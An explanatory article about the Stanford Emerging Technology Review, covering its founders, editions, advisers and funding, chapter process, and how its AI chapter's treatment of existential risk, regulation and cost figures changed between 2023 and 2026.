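# The Stanford Emerging Technology Review

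## What is the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, and who writes it?

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (the Review, or SETR in its own publications) is a report in which scientists and engineers at Stanford University explain ten fields of technology, including artificial intelligence, to American policymakers. Editions came out in November 2023, early 2025 and January 2026. Three parts of the university produce it: the School of Engineering, the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and the Hoover Institution, Stanford's public policy research centre. Axios, in *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023), called Hoover a "mainstream-conservative think tank" and said it was leading the effort. Most of the published information about the Review's history and working methods comes from Stanford and Hoover. The main outside sources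 are Axios and the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily.

Condoleezza Rice, the director of Hoover and a former secretary of state, founded the review with her three co-chairs, and together they wrote the foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023* (2023). They counted investors and corporate leaders as policymakers, alongside legislators, federal officials and state and local governments. They wrote that government leaders too often cannot follow the science, and that technologists know too little about policy to build safety and security into their products from the start. They also thought that policy experts with limited technical knowledge led too much of the work on technology policy, and they wanted scientists to lead, with social scientists helping to translate. They gave two examples of what might surprise a non-expert: biotechnology could change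 society as much as computing has, and a 72-hour supply of backup energy for the whole world would take two hundred years of lithium-ion battery production. They promised a lasting reference work without specific policy recommendations.

### Origins and launch

The people involved give several accounts of how the Review began. The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022) traced the idea to earlier symposiums and to Hoover's Technology, Economics, and Governance Working Group. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence and emerging technology, led that group with the economist John Taylor. The Hoover Institution singled out the 2021 symposium in Tech Track II, a series that brings the Defense Department and Silicon Valley together.

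At the launch a year later, Zegart and Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, credited Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who had visited Stanford and asked about its work on emerging technologies, according to the Hoover Institution. The co-chairs tell what is probably the same story in the 2023 foreword, without naming Warner. Senior officials came to campus in 2022 and asked what they needed to know. No one person had a good answer, so the university called in leading scholars for a day of briefings. The organisers concluded that one day was not enough and discovered that many of Stanford's leading scientists and engineers did not know one another. Axios reported that Rice gathered professors from across the campus, first over a series of lunches and then at a dinner at her house.

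Rice announced the project on 30 November 2022 at the Tech Track II symposium. She said Hoover knew how to bring ideas to policymakers but had nobody who could explain what was going on in nanotechnology, while Stanford had the leaders in all of these fields.

The launch followed on 14 November 2023 in Hoover's Hauck Auditorium, according to Stanford University's *Stanford Emerging Tech Review Launch*. Rice held the closing conversation with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He had just published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an attack on the precautionary principle, the idea that society should delay or resist a technology while its effects are unknown or in dispute. His example was nuclear power. President Nixon had called for a thousand American plants by 2000, and Andreessen argued that regulation driven by environmental fears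 cut the programme short. He granted that people can misuse technology. Andreessen does not sit on the Review's faculty council or advisory board.

One of those advisers, the former Stanford president John Hennessy, had warned the organisers that an annual report could not keep policymakers up to date, so they planned further reports, podcasts and events in Washington to supplement it.

### Editions and institutional home

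Stanford published no edition of the Review dated 2024. It explains on the Review's website that it postponed production until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025. The second edition came out only about fourteen months after the first. The third edition covers developments through December 2025, and the Hoover Institution scheduled its debut in Washington for 28 January 2026. Neither Hoover nor Stanford appears to have announced a 2027 edition. The page of Hoover's *Technology Policy Accelerator*, which lists an item from 25 August 2026, still features the 2026 edition.

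The Accelerator, which Zegart leads, is Hoover's research programme on emerging technology and geopolitics, and the Review remains part of it. A newer Hoover project, the Tech Futures Lab, runs scenario exercises and wargames to help the United States anticipate technological surprises. Zegart and the Review's editor also help to lead the Lab, but Hoover has listed the Lab and the Review as separate initiatives of the Accelerator and says it designed the Lab "to complement" the Review.

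### The people

Rice, Widom and Zegart have co-chaired the Review since it began. Taylor was the fourth co-chair for the 2023 and 2025 editions but is not listed for 2026. The co-chairs sign the forewords.

Herbert Lin has been the review's director and editor in chief since it began. He trained as a physicist, worked for the House Armed Services Committee in the late 1980s and then directed studies on computing and public policy at the National Research Council until 2014. Martin Giles, formerly of *The Economist* and *MIT Technology Review*, joined as managing editor for the 2025 edition and is also the Accelerator's executive director.

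The faculty council is responsible for the science. Its members are Stanford professors and fellows who each lead the work on one technology. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and founding co-director of HAI, has led the work on artificial intelligence for all three editions. Seven others have also served on all three: Drew Endy (biotechnology and synthetic biology), Dan Boneh (cryptography), Zhenan Bao (materials science), Kang Shen (neuroscience), Allison Okamura (robotics), Mark Horowitz (semiconductors) and Simone D'Amico (space). The energy specialist has changed with each edition, from Yi Cui, a materials scientist, to Sally Benson, who studies ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, to Steven Koonin, a physicist who was BP's chief scientist and later under secretary for science at the Department of Energy. Siegfried Glenzer, a fusion and laser physicist, sat on the council for the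 first two editions. Jon Simon, who works on quantum hardware, joined for the third.

Under the council, eighteen postdoctoral scholars and eleven undergraduates spent a year on interviews and background drafts for the first edition. Stanford University lists the postdoctoral scholars by field, with five in biotechnology and none in AI, so the list does not show who did the groundwork for the AI chapter. The later forewords give only a combined figure of "more than a dozen" postdoctoral and student researchers. According to Hoover's press release for the 2026 edition, the report draws on more than one hundred scholars in forty departments and institutes, but in the foreword the co-chairs use the same figure for their whole education campaign, of which the report is one part.

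HAI was a partner from the first edition, although the co-chairs did not always name it. Their 2023 foreword listed it as a founding partner with Hoover and the School of Engineering. Their essay published on the day of release, which otherwise follows the foreword closely, mentioned only Hoover and the engineering school, as did their 2025 foreword. HAI was listed again in 2026. IIF (2024), a finance industry trade association, included "HAI's role in the launch" among the topics of a conversation it published in February 2024. HAI's absence in 2025 looks like a difference in how the co-chairs gave credit, since Li and Zegart both held HAI posts throughout.

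### Advisers, interests and funding

The advisory board includes former officials, Stanford leaders and business people. The former officials include Robert Gates (secretary of defense), Steven Chu (secretary of energy), Sue Gordon (the second-ranking official in US national intelligence) and Jerry McNerney (congressman). The Stanford members include Lloyd Minor, the dean of medicine, and the physicist Norbert Holtkamp.

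Several advisers hold posts at companies with a stake in the technologies the Review covers, and their biographies in Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) disclose these posts. Hennessy is chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Thomas Siebel is chairman and chief executive of C3 AI, which sells AI software. Mary Meeker is a general partner of the investment firm BOND, and Peter Scher is vice chairman of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, now chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in AI.

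The biographies do not list every outside interest. Zegart also serves on the boards of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions and the American Funds/Capital Group. Hoover lists both posts on its Tech Futures Lab page, but her biography in the 2026 edition omits them. That edition names its advisers, but its front matter, acknowledgments and copyright page contain no funding statement or declaration of interests.

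In the acknowledgments, the co-chairs thank the board for advice on dealing with policymakers and the policy process, and they credit faculty and fellows with the writing. Nothing in the published account links an adviser's business to the text of a chapter.

### How a chapter comes about

For the chapter on AI, according to the co-chairs, Li leads the review of the field and gives a seminar on current work. Her audience includes faculty from her own and other disciplines, some invited as discussants, and advisory board members. Meanwhile, postdoctoral and student researchers interview specialists across Stanford and draft background material. They held a total of seventy-five interviews in thirty departments for the first edition's ten chapters. Faculty and fellows then turn this material into a chapter, adding ideas from their own research.

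When Hoover announced the project in 2022, it also assigned council members to gather feedback on accuracy before publication. Staff and undergraduates check facts and find references, and the Hoover Press turns the manuscript into a finished report. The co-chairs do not mention any peer review by scholars outside Stanford.

The Review is a collective text, and its co-chairs warn that contributors may not agree with all of it. They call it "a view from Stanford, not *the* view from Stanford". In 2023 and 2025 they presented it as the "best collective judgment" on the ten fields. In 2026 they described much the same process more modestly, as "an informed judgment" guided by the Review's own faculty.

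Chapters follow a common plan. In the 2026 edition each opens with three key takeaways, and then come four parts:

- an overview of the basic concepts and terms;
- key developments, meaning recent advances;
- "over the horizon", a look at where the technology may go next;
- policy issues for the coming years.

The first two editions covered policy under "over the horizon" instead of in its own section. The chapter structure varies where a field requires it. The quantum chapter, for example, discusses developments and outlook separately for computing, communication and sensing, and then has a shared policy section.

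Every chapter discusses economics and politics, because The Stanford Emerging Technology Review holds that an innovation needs more than a scientific breakthrough to succeed. The executive summary of the 2026 report uses the printing press as an example. Gutenberg had it in 1452, but newspapers didn't succeed until more than 150 years later, when Dutch printers made them profitable by using less paper.

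Two more chapters cover all the fields. One collects themes that recur across them, twelve in 2023 and fifteen in 2026. One theme added in 2025 was "frontier bias", the Review's term for assuming that only the newest technologies can be transformative. The other chapter sorts the ten technologies by their relevance to economic growth, national security, the environment and energy, health, and civil society.

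### The ten technologies

The organisers chose fields in which Stanford is strong and which appear on government lists of critical technologies, especially the White House's. In Stanford University's *Technology Areas 2026*, they also cite lists from industry, universities and think tanks, and decline to rank the ten fields. The contents pages of the three editions show little change in the selection.

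| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Biotechnology and synthetic biology | Biotechnology and synthetic biology | Biotechnology and synthetic biology |
| Cryptography | Cryptography | Cryptography and computer security |
| Materials science | Materials science | Materials science |
| Neuroscience | Neuroscience | Neuroscience |
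| Robotics | Robotics | Robotics |
| Semiconductors | Semiconductors | Semiconductors |
| Space | Space | Space |
| Sustainable energy technologies | Sustainable energy technologies | Energy technologies |
| Nuclear technologies | Lasers | Quantum technologies |

For the 2025 edition, the editors merged nuclear power into the energy chapter and added a chapter on lasers in its place. A year later, they moved lasers into the chapter on common themes, reasoning that lasers mostly enable other technologies, and replaced the laser chapter with one on quantum technologies.

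That last change reversed an earlier decision. In Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* (2025), the co-chairs kept quantum computing in the semiconductor chapter to make the point that even a quantum breakthrough would leave many computing needs unmet. They said they gave it a separate chapter in 2026 because of the amount of current interest and concern.

In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs correctly count nine chapters in common with the 2025 edition, but they count eight common to all three editions when, by subject, there are nine. The count would be eight if energy became a new subject when it absorbed nuclear power, but in the 2025 foreword the co-chairs counted energy as unchanged. Perhaps they subtracted one chapter for each revision and overlooked that lasers had been added in one revision and dropped in the next. The website is even less reliable,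 since its introductory text describes the ten fields of 2023, including nuclear technologies, directly above the list for 2026.

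## What does the Review say about AI, and how has that changed?

AI is the subject of the first chapter in every edition of the Review. The newest version, Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), credits three expert contributors: Fei-Fei Li, who leads the Review's work on AI; Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science; and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science. Much of the basic explanation has stayed the same, often word for word, since Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but the treatment of risk and regulation has changed a good deal. For example, the 2026 chapter no longer mentions the disagreement among AI experts, described in 2023, about whether the technology threatened human survival.

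### The 2026 chapter

Li, Manning and Reuel compare the importance of AI to that of electricity and the internet. Much of today's AI relies on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following explicit instructions. A traditional machine-learning model solves only one kind of problem, while a foundation model learns from vast and varied data and can handle many tasks.

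The best-known foundation models are large language models (LLMs), which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. "Thank you" is far more common than "thank zebras", so an LLM drafting a thank-you note is unlikely to mention zebras. LLMs beat the median human score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and on an exam in obstetrics and gynaecology. Li and her colleagues caution that a model can pass such a test without mastering the skill behind it. They consider how to measure models' real abilities an open research problem.

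The Review also distinguishes three degrees of openness. Developers of closed-source models keep the workings confidential, developers of open-weight models publish only the weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training), and developers of open-source models publish code, data and architecture. The open-weight category is new in 2026 and useful, but the Review does not apply it consistently. It calls DeepSeek's models open source, although the Chinese company has not published its training data.

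The chapter lists seven weaknesses of current systems. AI generally cannot explain its reasoning or identify its sources, which matters most in fields such as medicine. It reproduces biases in its training data, so facial recognition makes more mistakes with people from ethnic groups that were scarce in that data. An attacker can make a model mistake a stop sign for a yield sign by changing a few pixels in ways invisible to the naked eye. LLMs may disclose personal information from their training data. People also trust AI too readily. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure.

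Models also hallucinate, producing plausible falsehoods. In September 2024 a Stanford professor asked a model for ten of her publications. It listed five real ones and made up five others, with titles and summaries. When she pointed out that the last two were hallucinations, the model replaced them with two more. Researchers are working on all these problems, but their solutions often fail outside the cases they were designed for.

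The seventh weakness is that deepfakes, which are realistic but fake audio and video, are easy to make. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave three examples: a fake recording of a Slovak candidate discussing how to buy votes, robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden, and Indian campaign videos of dead politicians speaking. Drawing on newer evidence, Li and her colleagues report in the 2026 chapter that deepfakes disrupted the 2024 US elections less than many people had feared, and that cruder "cheap fakes" were more common. They remain concerned about future elections.

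AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little human input, appear in the part of the chapter about the future. Companies already use them for customer service and invoices, but Li and her colleagues see three technical limits:

- Memory: a model can handle only a certain amount of text at once, and agents still struggle to retain details from one session to the next.
- Reliability: an agent may drift from its original goal, repeat the same steps in an endless loop, or use up its computing resources.
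- Interoperability: most agents cannot easily communicate with other agents or outside systems. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives them a common way to connect to tools and data.

The Review also expects progress to depend more on efficiency and less on size. One method is to do each calculation with fewer digits. This makes individual results less accurate, but many of the errors average out over the huge number of calculations in training.

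The policy section covers jobs, regulation, competition with China, export controls, military use, copyright and the movement of AI talent from universities to industry. The Review considers routine office work more exposed than physical labour. It notes that some companies accept mediocre work from AI because it costs less than employing people, and that retraining does not help if there are no new jobs. It adds that new technologies have not historically caused a long-term net loss of jobs.

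One forecast became firmer without any visible new evidence. The 2025 Review reported that "some researchers" expected AI to enter more workers' routines or replace them within five to ten years. The 2026 Review states the same prediction directly, and its supporting note cites a working paper from January 2024.

The Review contrasts American companies' strategy of building increasingly capable models with China's strategy of spreading existing AI through schools, factories and government. It leaves open whether copyright law allows developers to train models on public web data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers does not resolve the question, because an out-of-court settlement sets no precedent.

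### AI in the other chapters

Elsewhere in the 2026 edition, AI is both a tool for other fields and a source of demand for their products. The first key takeaway in the Review's *Robotics* (2026) is that AI could greatly improve complex robots, but the pace depends on good training data. Engineers must also combine foundation models with simulations and an understanding of the physical world. The Review's robotics web page lists AI, better control systems and better actuators (the parts that make a robot move) among the advances that humanoid robots need before they can be practical and safe.

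According to the executive summary from Stanford University, AI could predict new materials and find new uses for known ones, but materials science needs more computing power. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes a field that is advancing to meet AI's needs, with demand from AI driving advances in chip fabrication, memory and photonic links, which carry data as light.

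In *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026), Herbert Lin, the Review's editor in chief, describes how AI and other fields advance one another. AI helps materials scientists screen candidate compounds, materials science yields better semiconductors, and more efficient chips reduce the cost of training AI. Lin also uses AI to illustrate how unevenly technology advances. Enthusiasm for AI collapsed in two "AI winters", one after the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s and another after that of the 1980s. He cites research on hallucinations as a case of basic science coming after a product, since millions of people were using LLMs before anyone understood why the models make things up.

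The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Technology Applications by Policy Area* (2026) describes AI's benefits and drawbacks in each policy area. AI can help farmers decide what to harvest, for example, but training and running it takes a lot of energy. Military uses range from maintaining equipment and managing medical records to recognising targets and operating drone swarms.

### The disappearance of existential risk

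The first two key takeaways in the AI chapter have changed only in detail since 2023, but the third has had a new subject in every edition.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third key takeaway | Experts disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk and whether its current weaknesses matter more | Mandatory governance will meet stiff opposition, while voluntary regimes are more likely to win support | Nations are competing to shape global rules and standards for AI |
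| Section on existential concerns | Yes, quoting the extinction statement | Yes, without the statement | None |
| US regulation covered | Early ideas for an AI agency, licensing and registration | President Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047 | President Trump's executive order, his AI Action Plan and selected state laws |

The 2023 chapter presented both sides of the debate about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. It began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Some people saw the first signs of AGI in LLMs, and because AGI would run on computers, it might learn much faster than people and soon surpass them. In May 2023, senior AI researchers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", fearing that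 future systems could endanger humanity without good governance. Critics replied that unlikely doomsday scenarios distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and job losses.

The 2025 chapter kept the section title "Existential Concerns About AI" but cut the extinction statement and the fear behind it. It added that nobody had presented substantial evidence that current models showed sparks of AGI. It kept the critics' reply in full and added hallucinations to the list of present harms. The section now reads oddly, because the critics dismiss "doomsday scenarios" that it no longer describes. The chapter still mentions catastrophe in its third takeaway and in the passages on regulation.

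The 2026 edition has no such section. The AI chapter, the two chapters that cover all ten fields and the executive summary do not mention existential risk, AGI, loss of control or AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A few passages touch on related subjects. Goal drift, one of the listed faults of agents, is a small-scale failure to pursue the intended goal, but the contributors treat it as a defect that makes agents less useful. In the chapter on common themes, Lin reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was astonished by recent progress and expects AI to surpass human intelligence. Lin uses this example to argue that even experts cannot predict the pace of technology, and does not mention that Hinton signed the extinction statement.

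The chapter on policy areas discusses human control of AI only in relation to weapons. Many observers expect militaries to let computers make decisions about lethal force, while others insist that people must keep making those decisions. Adversaries may not share the Pentagon's ethical limits on AI, especially in nuclear command and control. The 2025 AI chapter recorded that the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but the 2026 version omits this.

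The Review gives no reason for any of these changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, within days of the Review's debut in Washington. It treats loss of control as a risk in its own right and records that experts still disagree about how likely it is. The Review's 2026 AI chapter does not mention this debate.

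### From whether to regulate to who makes the rules

The passages on regulation have moved in a similar direction. In 2023 the Review took a position on what regulation could achieve, calling research on foundational AI "difficult if not impossible to regulate" because other nations would continue it whatever the United States did. It predicted that voluntary restraint by companies would fail for much the same reason. It described rules for particular uses of AI as easier, since health care, finance and law already had regulators.

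The 2025 Review was more precise about the obstacle, saying that regulating research across borders was difficult even among like-minded countries and that agreement between rivals might be impossible. It still expressed doubt that companies facing foreign competition would restrain their own research. That doubt is hard to reconcile with its third takeaway, that voluntary regimes have the better prospects. The two claims are compatible only if companies are more willing to accept voluntary rules than to slow their research because of them.

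The 2025 chapter also contained the most material on laws and commitments aimed at preventing severe harm. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain advanced systems to tell the government when they were training them and to share safety test results. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms unless they had taken certain precautions, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The chapter listed three objections to the bill: it defined advanced models poorly, burdened start-ups and universities, and held developers responsible for what others built with their models. It did not give the supporters' case in similar detail. It also described the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen AI organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risks.

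The 2026 chapter omits SB 1047, the Commitments, and the argument about whether anyone can regulate foundational research. Li and her colleagues concentrate on what governments have done. Trump revoked Biden's order and issued his own to remove restrictions on AI. A table lists measures in three states: Colorado's duties to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, a Texas ban on certain manipulative and discriminatory uses, and California's requirement that developers disclose training data. According to the chapter, supporters see the states as places to test policies, while critics say the patchwork of laws hampers business between states.

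The table in the January 2026 version of the chapter does not name SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This is probably because of timing. Li and her colleagues say they were writing in September 2025, and the latest event they mention is a judge's preliminary approval of the Anthropic settlement on 25 September, four days before California's governor signed SB 53. But according to the copyright page, the text includes updates through December 2025, and by that standard the table should have included the law.

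The Review covers AI policy abroad more fully than before. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems and foundation models. Thirteen independent experts, with input from nearly a thousand participants, wrote a code of practice that gives developers of foundation models a recognised way to meet some of those requirements. The Review also describes how the international AI summits shifted from a focus on safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 to a focus on innovation and adoption in France in 2025. Its own chapters changed in much the same direction over the same period, though the two changes may be unrelated.

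### How well the figures hold up

All three editions use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to convey the scale of AI. The estimate of the model's training text grew a hundredfold, from about a million books in the 2023 edition to about 100 million in the next two. The first estimate was not a simple misprint, because each book count fits the other measure given with it. At 100,000 words a book, 100 million books contain the stated 10 trillion words, and a million books would fill the "hundreds of gigabytes" given in 2023. No edition cites a source for its figure or explains the change.

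The Review estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost a "few hundred million dollars." This is consistent with the 25,000 chips reportedly used, which at $10,000 each would cost $250 million, plus other equipment. The Review puts the electricity for training at 50 million kilowatt-hours, which it correctly equates to a year's use by about 4,500 American homes. However, its note cites a blog post about ChatGPT from December 2022, before GPT-4 came out. The intended source is probably a July 2023 article on GPT-4's footprint by the same blogger, Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen.

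The figure of 2 watt-hours per ChatGPT query comes from another of Ludvigsen's posts from July 2023. At 200 million queries a day, that comes to 400,000 kilowatt-hours, or about $40,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which matches the chapter's rough totals. In a note, Li and her colleagues add that other estimates are all "in the range of a few watt-hours", but this was no longer true when they wrote it. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours per query in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, and the next month OpenAI told Axios that users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Together these figures give 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day.

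The chapter's figure per query is about six times Altman's, but its number of queries is far too low, so the two differences largely cancel out. Altman did not explain how he calculated his average, which may hide wide variation. The contributors note that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had substantially raised the cost of running AI over the past year, but they left the 2023 estimate unchanged.

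The text also contains several smaller errors in dates and sources. It dates the launch of Trump's AI Action Plan to August 2025, but its own note gives the correct date, 23 July. It attributes investment figures to the 2025 edition of the AI Index, an annual report from HAI, but cites the 2024 edition. According to these figures, private funding for generative AI rose 18.7 percent to $33.94 billion in 2024, which implies about $28.6 billion for 2023. The Review's 2025 edition gave $25.2 billion for 2023, so a reader comparing the two editions of the Review would calculate growth of 35 percent. The AI Index may have revised its data.

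The figures for the size of the global AI market are also hard to compare. The 2025 edition used Grand View Research's estimate of $196.63 billion for 2023, and the 2026 edition uses Statista's projection of $244.22 billion for 2025. The Review also repeats an April 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add $7 trillion to global GDP if businesses adopted it widely. The AI chapter still calls this "one estimate", but the chapter on policy areas now says generative AI "is expected" to add that amount.

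The account of agents also reflects when it was written. The 2025 chapter had no section on them, and the 2026 chapter describes the agents of September 2025 as able to set daily agendas and process invoices but lacking the memory for many longer tasks.

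## Does the Review recommend policies?

The Review does not recommend policies, according to its co-chairs. In the foreword to Stanford University's 2026 edition, they write that they deliberately "offer no specific policy recommendations". They argue that Washington has plenty of reports whose recommendations are forgotten or outdated. It also has many opinions but few expert insights based on research, so they wrote a reference work with the mission of "informing, not advocating". At the launch in the US Capitol on 28 January 2026, Rice said that the report "is not about policy recommendations", but that a better understanding of the technologies would lead to better policy (Hoover Institution, 2026).

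The rule applies to the collective text, not to its contributors, some of whom advise officials or write about policy. The foreword gives an email address for readers who want policy ideas. The rule also suits the Review because its contributors need not agree on what governments should do.

### Describing, judging and prescribing

The Review's 2026 edition makes very few specific policy recommendations, meaning ones that name a body and the action it should take. It contains a good deal of looser advice about what governments should do, without naming both.

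The Stanford Emerging Technology Review comes closest to neutral description in its AI chapter's passage on export controls. Li and her colleagues write that policymakers can restrain competitors through controls, speed up innovation at home and the adoption of American products abroad, or attempt both. They do not choose among these options, though they suggest that open-source models and cheaper training methods may weaken the controls. Reports at the time described an arrangement that would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China and give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Policy has become less settled since then. In March 2026 CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, described Washington as easing export licences for cutting-edge chips. The next month, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) described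 a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry where there had once been bipartisan agreement.

In a key takeaway on semiconductors, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review concludes that containing China limits its capabilities in the short term but will probably make it less dependent on the West, and so less vulnerable to Western pressure later. It reports that the export controls have led to delays, higher prices and postponed factories in China, but also to massive subsidies, smuggling, and a Chinese ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A later assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly found in May 2026 that China had responded to every tightening with more state-backed investment, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War with China Is Failing*. The Review's takeaway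 is a judgement, not a recommendation, because someone who valued a few years' delay highly enough could accept it and still favour the controls.

The takeaway on space policy combines fact and judgement. According to the executive summary from Stanford University, the Trump administration has shifted priorities towards human exploration of the Moon and Mars at the expense of robotic missions, space science and aeronautics, and this may endanger America's long-term lead in talent and technology. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) supports the factual part, showing the agency's total falling from $24.8 billion in 2025 to $18.8 billion in 2026 while exploration rises from $7.7 billion to $8.3 billion. The takeaway calls the cuts "planned", and so far they have not been enacted. Congress rejected the deep cuts for 2026, according to Exterra JSC's *Congressional Budget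 Victory Cements NASA’s Commercial-First Strategy*. The White House proposed cuts again for 2027, and The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate* (2026) noted that the top Republican on the responsible Senate subcommittee had rejected them.

On materials science, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review moved from a judgement to a prescription between editions. In 2023 the Review stated that the structure of funding did not work well for moving the field's results into use. By 2025 the wording had become that future progress "requires new funding mechanisms", and the Review's *Materials Science* (2026) keeps it. The takeaway does not name a funder or a mechanism.

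The Review's most urgent language is about biotechnology. *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) warns that without "swift and ambitious actions" the United States risks technological surprise and a loss of sovereignty in the field. As evidence, it reports that Chinese researchers published nearly 350 highly cited papers on synthetic biology in 2023, compared with 41 from the United States. It also estimates that turning biology into a general-purpose technology might take $100 billion of foundational research over twenty years, and adds that no such coordinated effort is under way. This is close to a recommendation, since it includes a sum and a timetable, but the chapter does not say who should spend the money. The chapter ends, however, by remarking that calls for action from Western researchers simply help to spur more investment by Beijing.

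Herbert Lin makes the plainest prescriptions in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, in his chapter on common themes. He writes that the United States "urgently needs" to improve its science and mathematics education, give skilled immigrants better ways to stay, and invest more in human capital. He compares sweeping limits on collaboration with foreign scientists to using a meat axe where a scalpel would do. Lin does not name an agency, a visa or a budget. Passages like these comply with the co-chairs' rule only because it excludes *specific* recommendations.

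### The argument for basic research

The foreword comes closest to advocacy when it discusses basic research, which seeks understanding without a foreseeable commercial use. The co-chairs first note that companies build products on openly published academic work, often decades after the work began. Google grew out of a National Science Foundation grant to Stanford professors who were studying digital libraries in 1993, when there were about a hundred websites. Lin adds the example of number theory, which mathematicians studied for decades before it became the foundation of modern cryptography. He also cites research showing that more than 80 percent of the algorithms in use today originated outside industrial research. The individual cases are all successes, so they show that basic research can have enormous benefits, but not how often it does. The co-chairs acknowledge that it often fails.

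They next argue that only the federal government can make large, risky investments in basic science at universities and national laboratories. But Lin reports that the government supplied 55 percent of the $108.8 billion that universities spent on research and development in 2023, a smaller share than a decade earlier. Other funders covered the rest, though not all of that work was basic research. Companies have also done foundational science, notably at Bell Labs and IBM, but Lin says that most corporate research is now applied and proprietary, and that federal laboratories concentrate on particular missions.

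The co-chairs then point out that federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. Elsewhere in the same edition, Lin gives a newer figure of 0.63 percent for 2022. These figures cover all federal research and development, including weapons development, not just basic research. Starting in 1964 also makes the fall look steeper, because spending on the Apollo programme was then at its height. The share fell by about two-thirds, but the American economy was roughly five times as large in 2022 as in 1964 after inflation, so the government still spent more on research and development in real terms.

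More recent events better support the co-chairs. According to Lin, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $53 billion for basic research, but Congress provided only $39 billion. He expects that cuts since 2023 have significantly reduced university research spending.

The argument also covers people and computers, with AI as the main example. In 2022, the latest year for which the foreword or the AI chapter gives figures, 70.71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, 19.95 percent into academia and 0.76 percent into government. Li and her colleagues describe the country as "eating its seed corn", and the co-chairs worry that too few will be left to teach the next generation.

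The gap in computing power is much wider. In 2024 Princeton University said it would use endowment funds to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, while Meta planned to have 350,000 of them by the end of the year for about $10 billion. A federal programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, gives academics shared access to chips and data. The CREATE AI Act of 2025 would provide $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, whereas high-tech companies invested more than $27 billion in AI in 2023. The co-chairs conclude that independent analysis of AI models' weaknesses and risks will become more important, but also harder for anyone outside the leading companies.

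### When might China overtake?

The last part of the argument is about China, which still spends less on basic research than the United States. The co-chairs write that China's spending is rising six times as fast and could take the lead by the end of the decade. Their chart uses data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and assumes that the rate of change between 2012 and 2024 will continue. It leaves out the cuts to federal research that the Trump administration proposed for 2026, which would let China take the lead sooner. It also counts basic research funded by all sources, including companies, so it does not show how the two governments' spending compares.

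The date is sensitive to small changes in growth. If both countries' spending grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of years until they are equal is

ln(R) ÷ (c − u),

where R is American spending divided by Chinese spending at the start, and c and u are the Chinese and American growth rates, continuously compounded. The chart does not give the yearly amounts needed to calculate R. But if the two lines cross in 2030, that is six years after the last year of the trend, and the effect of slower growth follows from the formula. If China's growth advantage, c − u, shrank by a quarter, the wait would be eight years and the crossing would come in 2032. If it halved, the wait would double and the crossing would come in 2036. Some slowdown is plausible, since rapid percentage growth becomes harder to sustain as the sums get larger. Lin's own forecast is more cautious. He expects China to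 overtake "within a decade", based on a comparison of two methods of measuring annual increases.

The co-chairs cite other evidence that China is catching up. Zegart co-wrote a study showing that more than half of the leading researchers behind DeepSeek's language model were educated and trained entirely in China. China has also passed the United States in the Nature Index, which counts contributions to 82 leading science journals. The foreword gives the year China did so as 2024, but the article it cites is from May 2023.

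### A university asking for university funding

Stanford has an interest in the conclusion. Its laboratories compete for federal grants, and the professors responsible for the Review's scientific content work at the kind of institution that would benefit. This conflict of interest is more direct than any arising from the advisers' posts at technology companies. The co-chairs do not address it in the foreword, although they admit that universities have to regain the trust of the American people.

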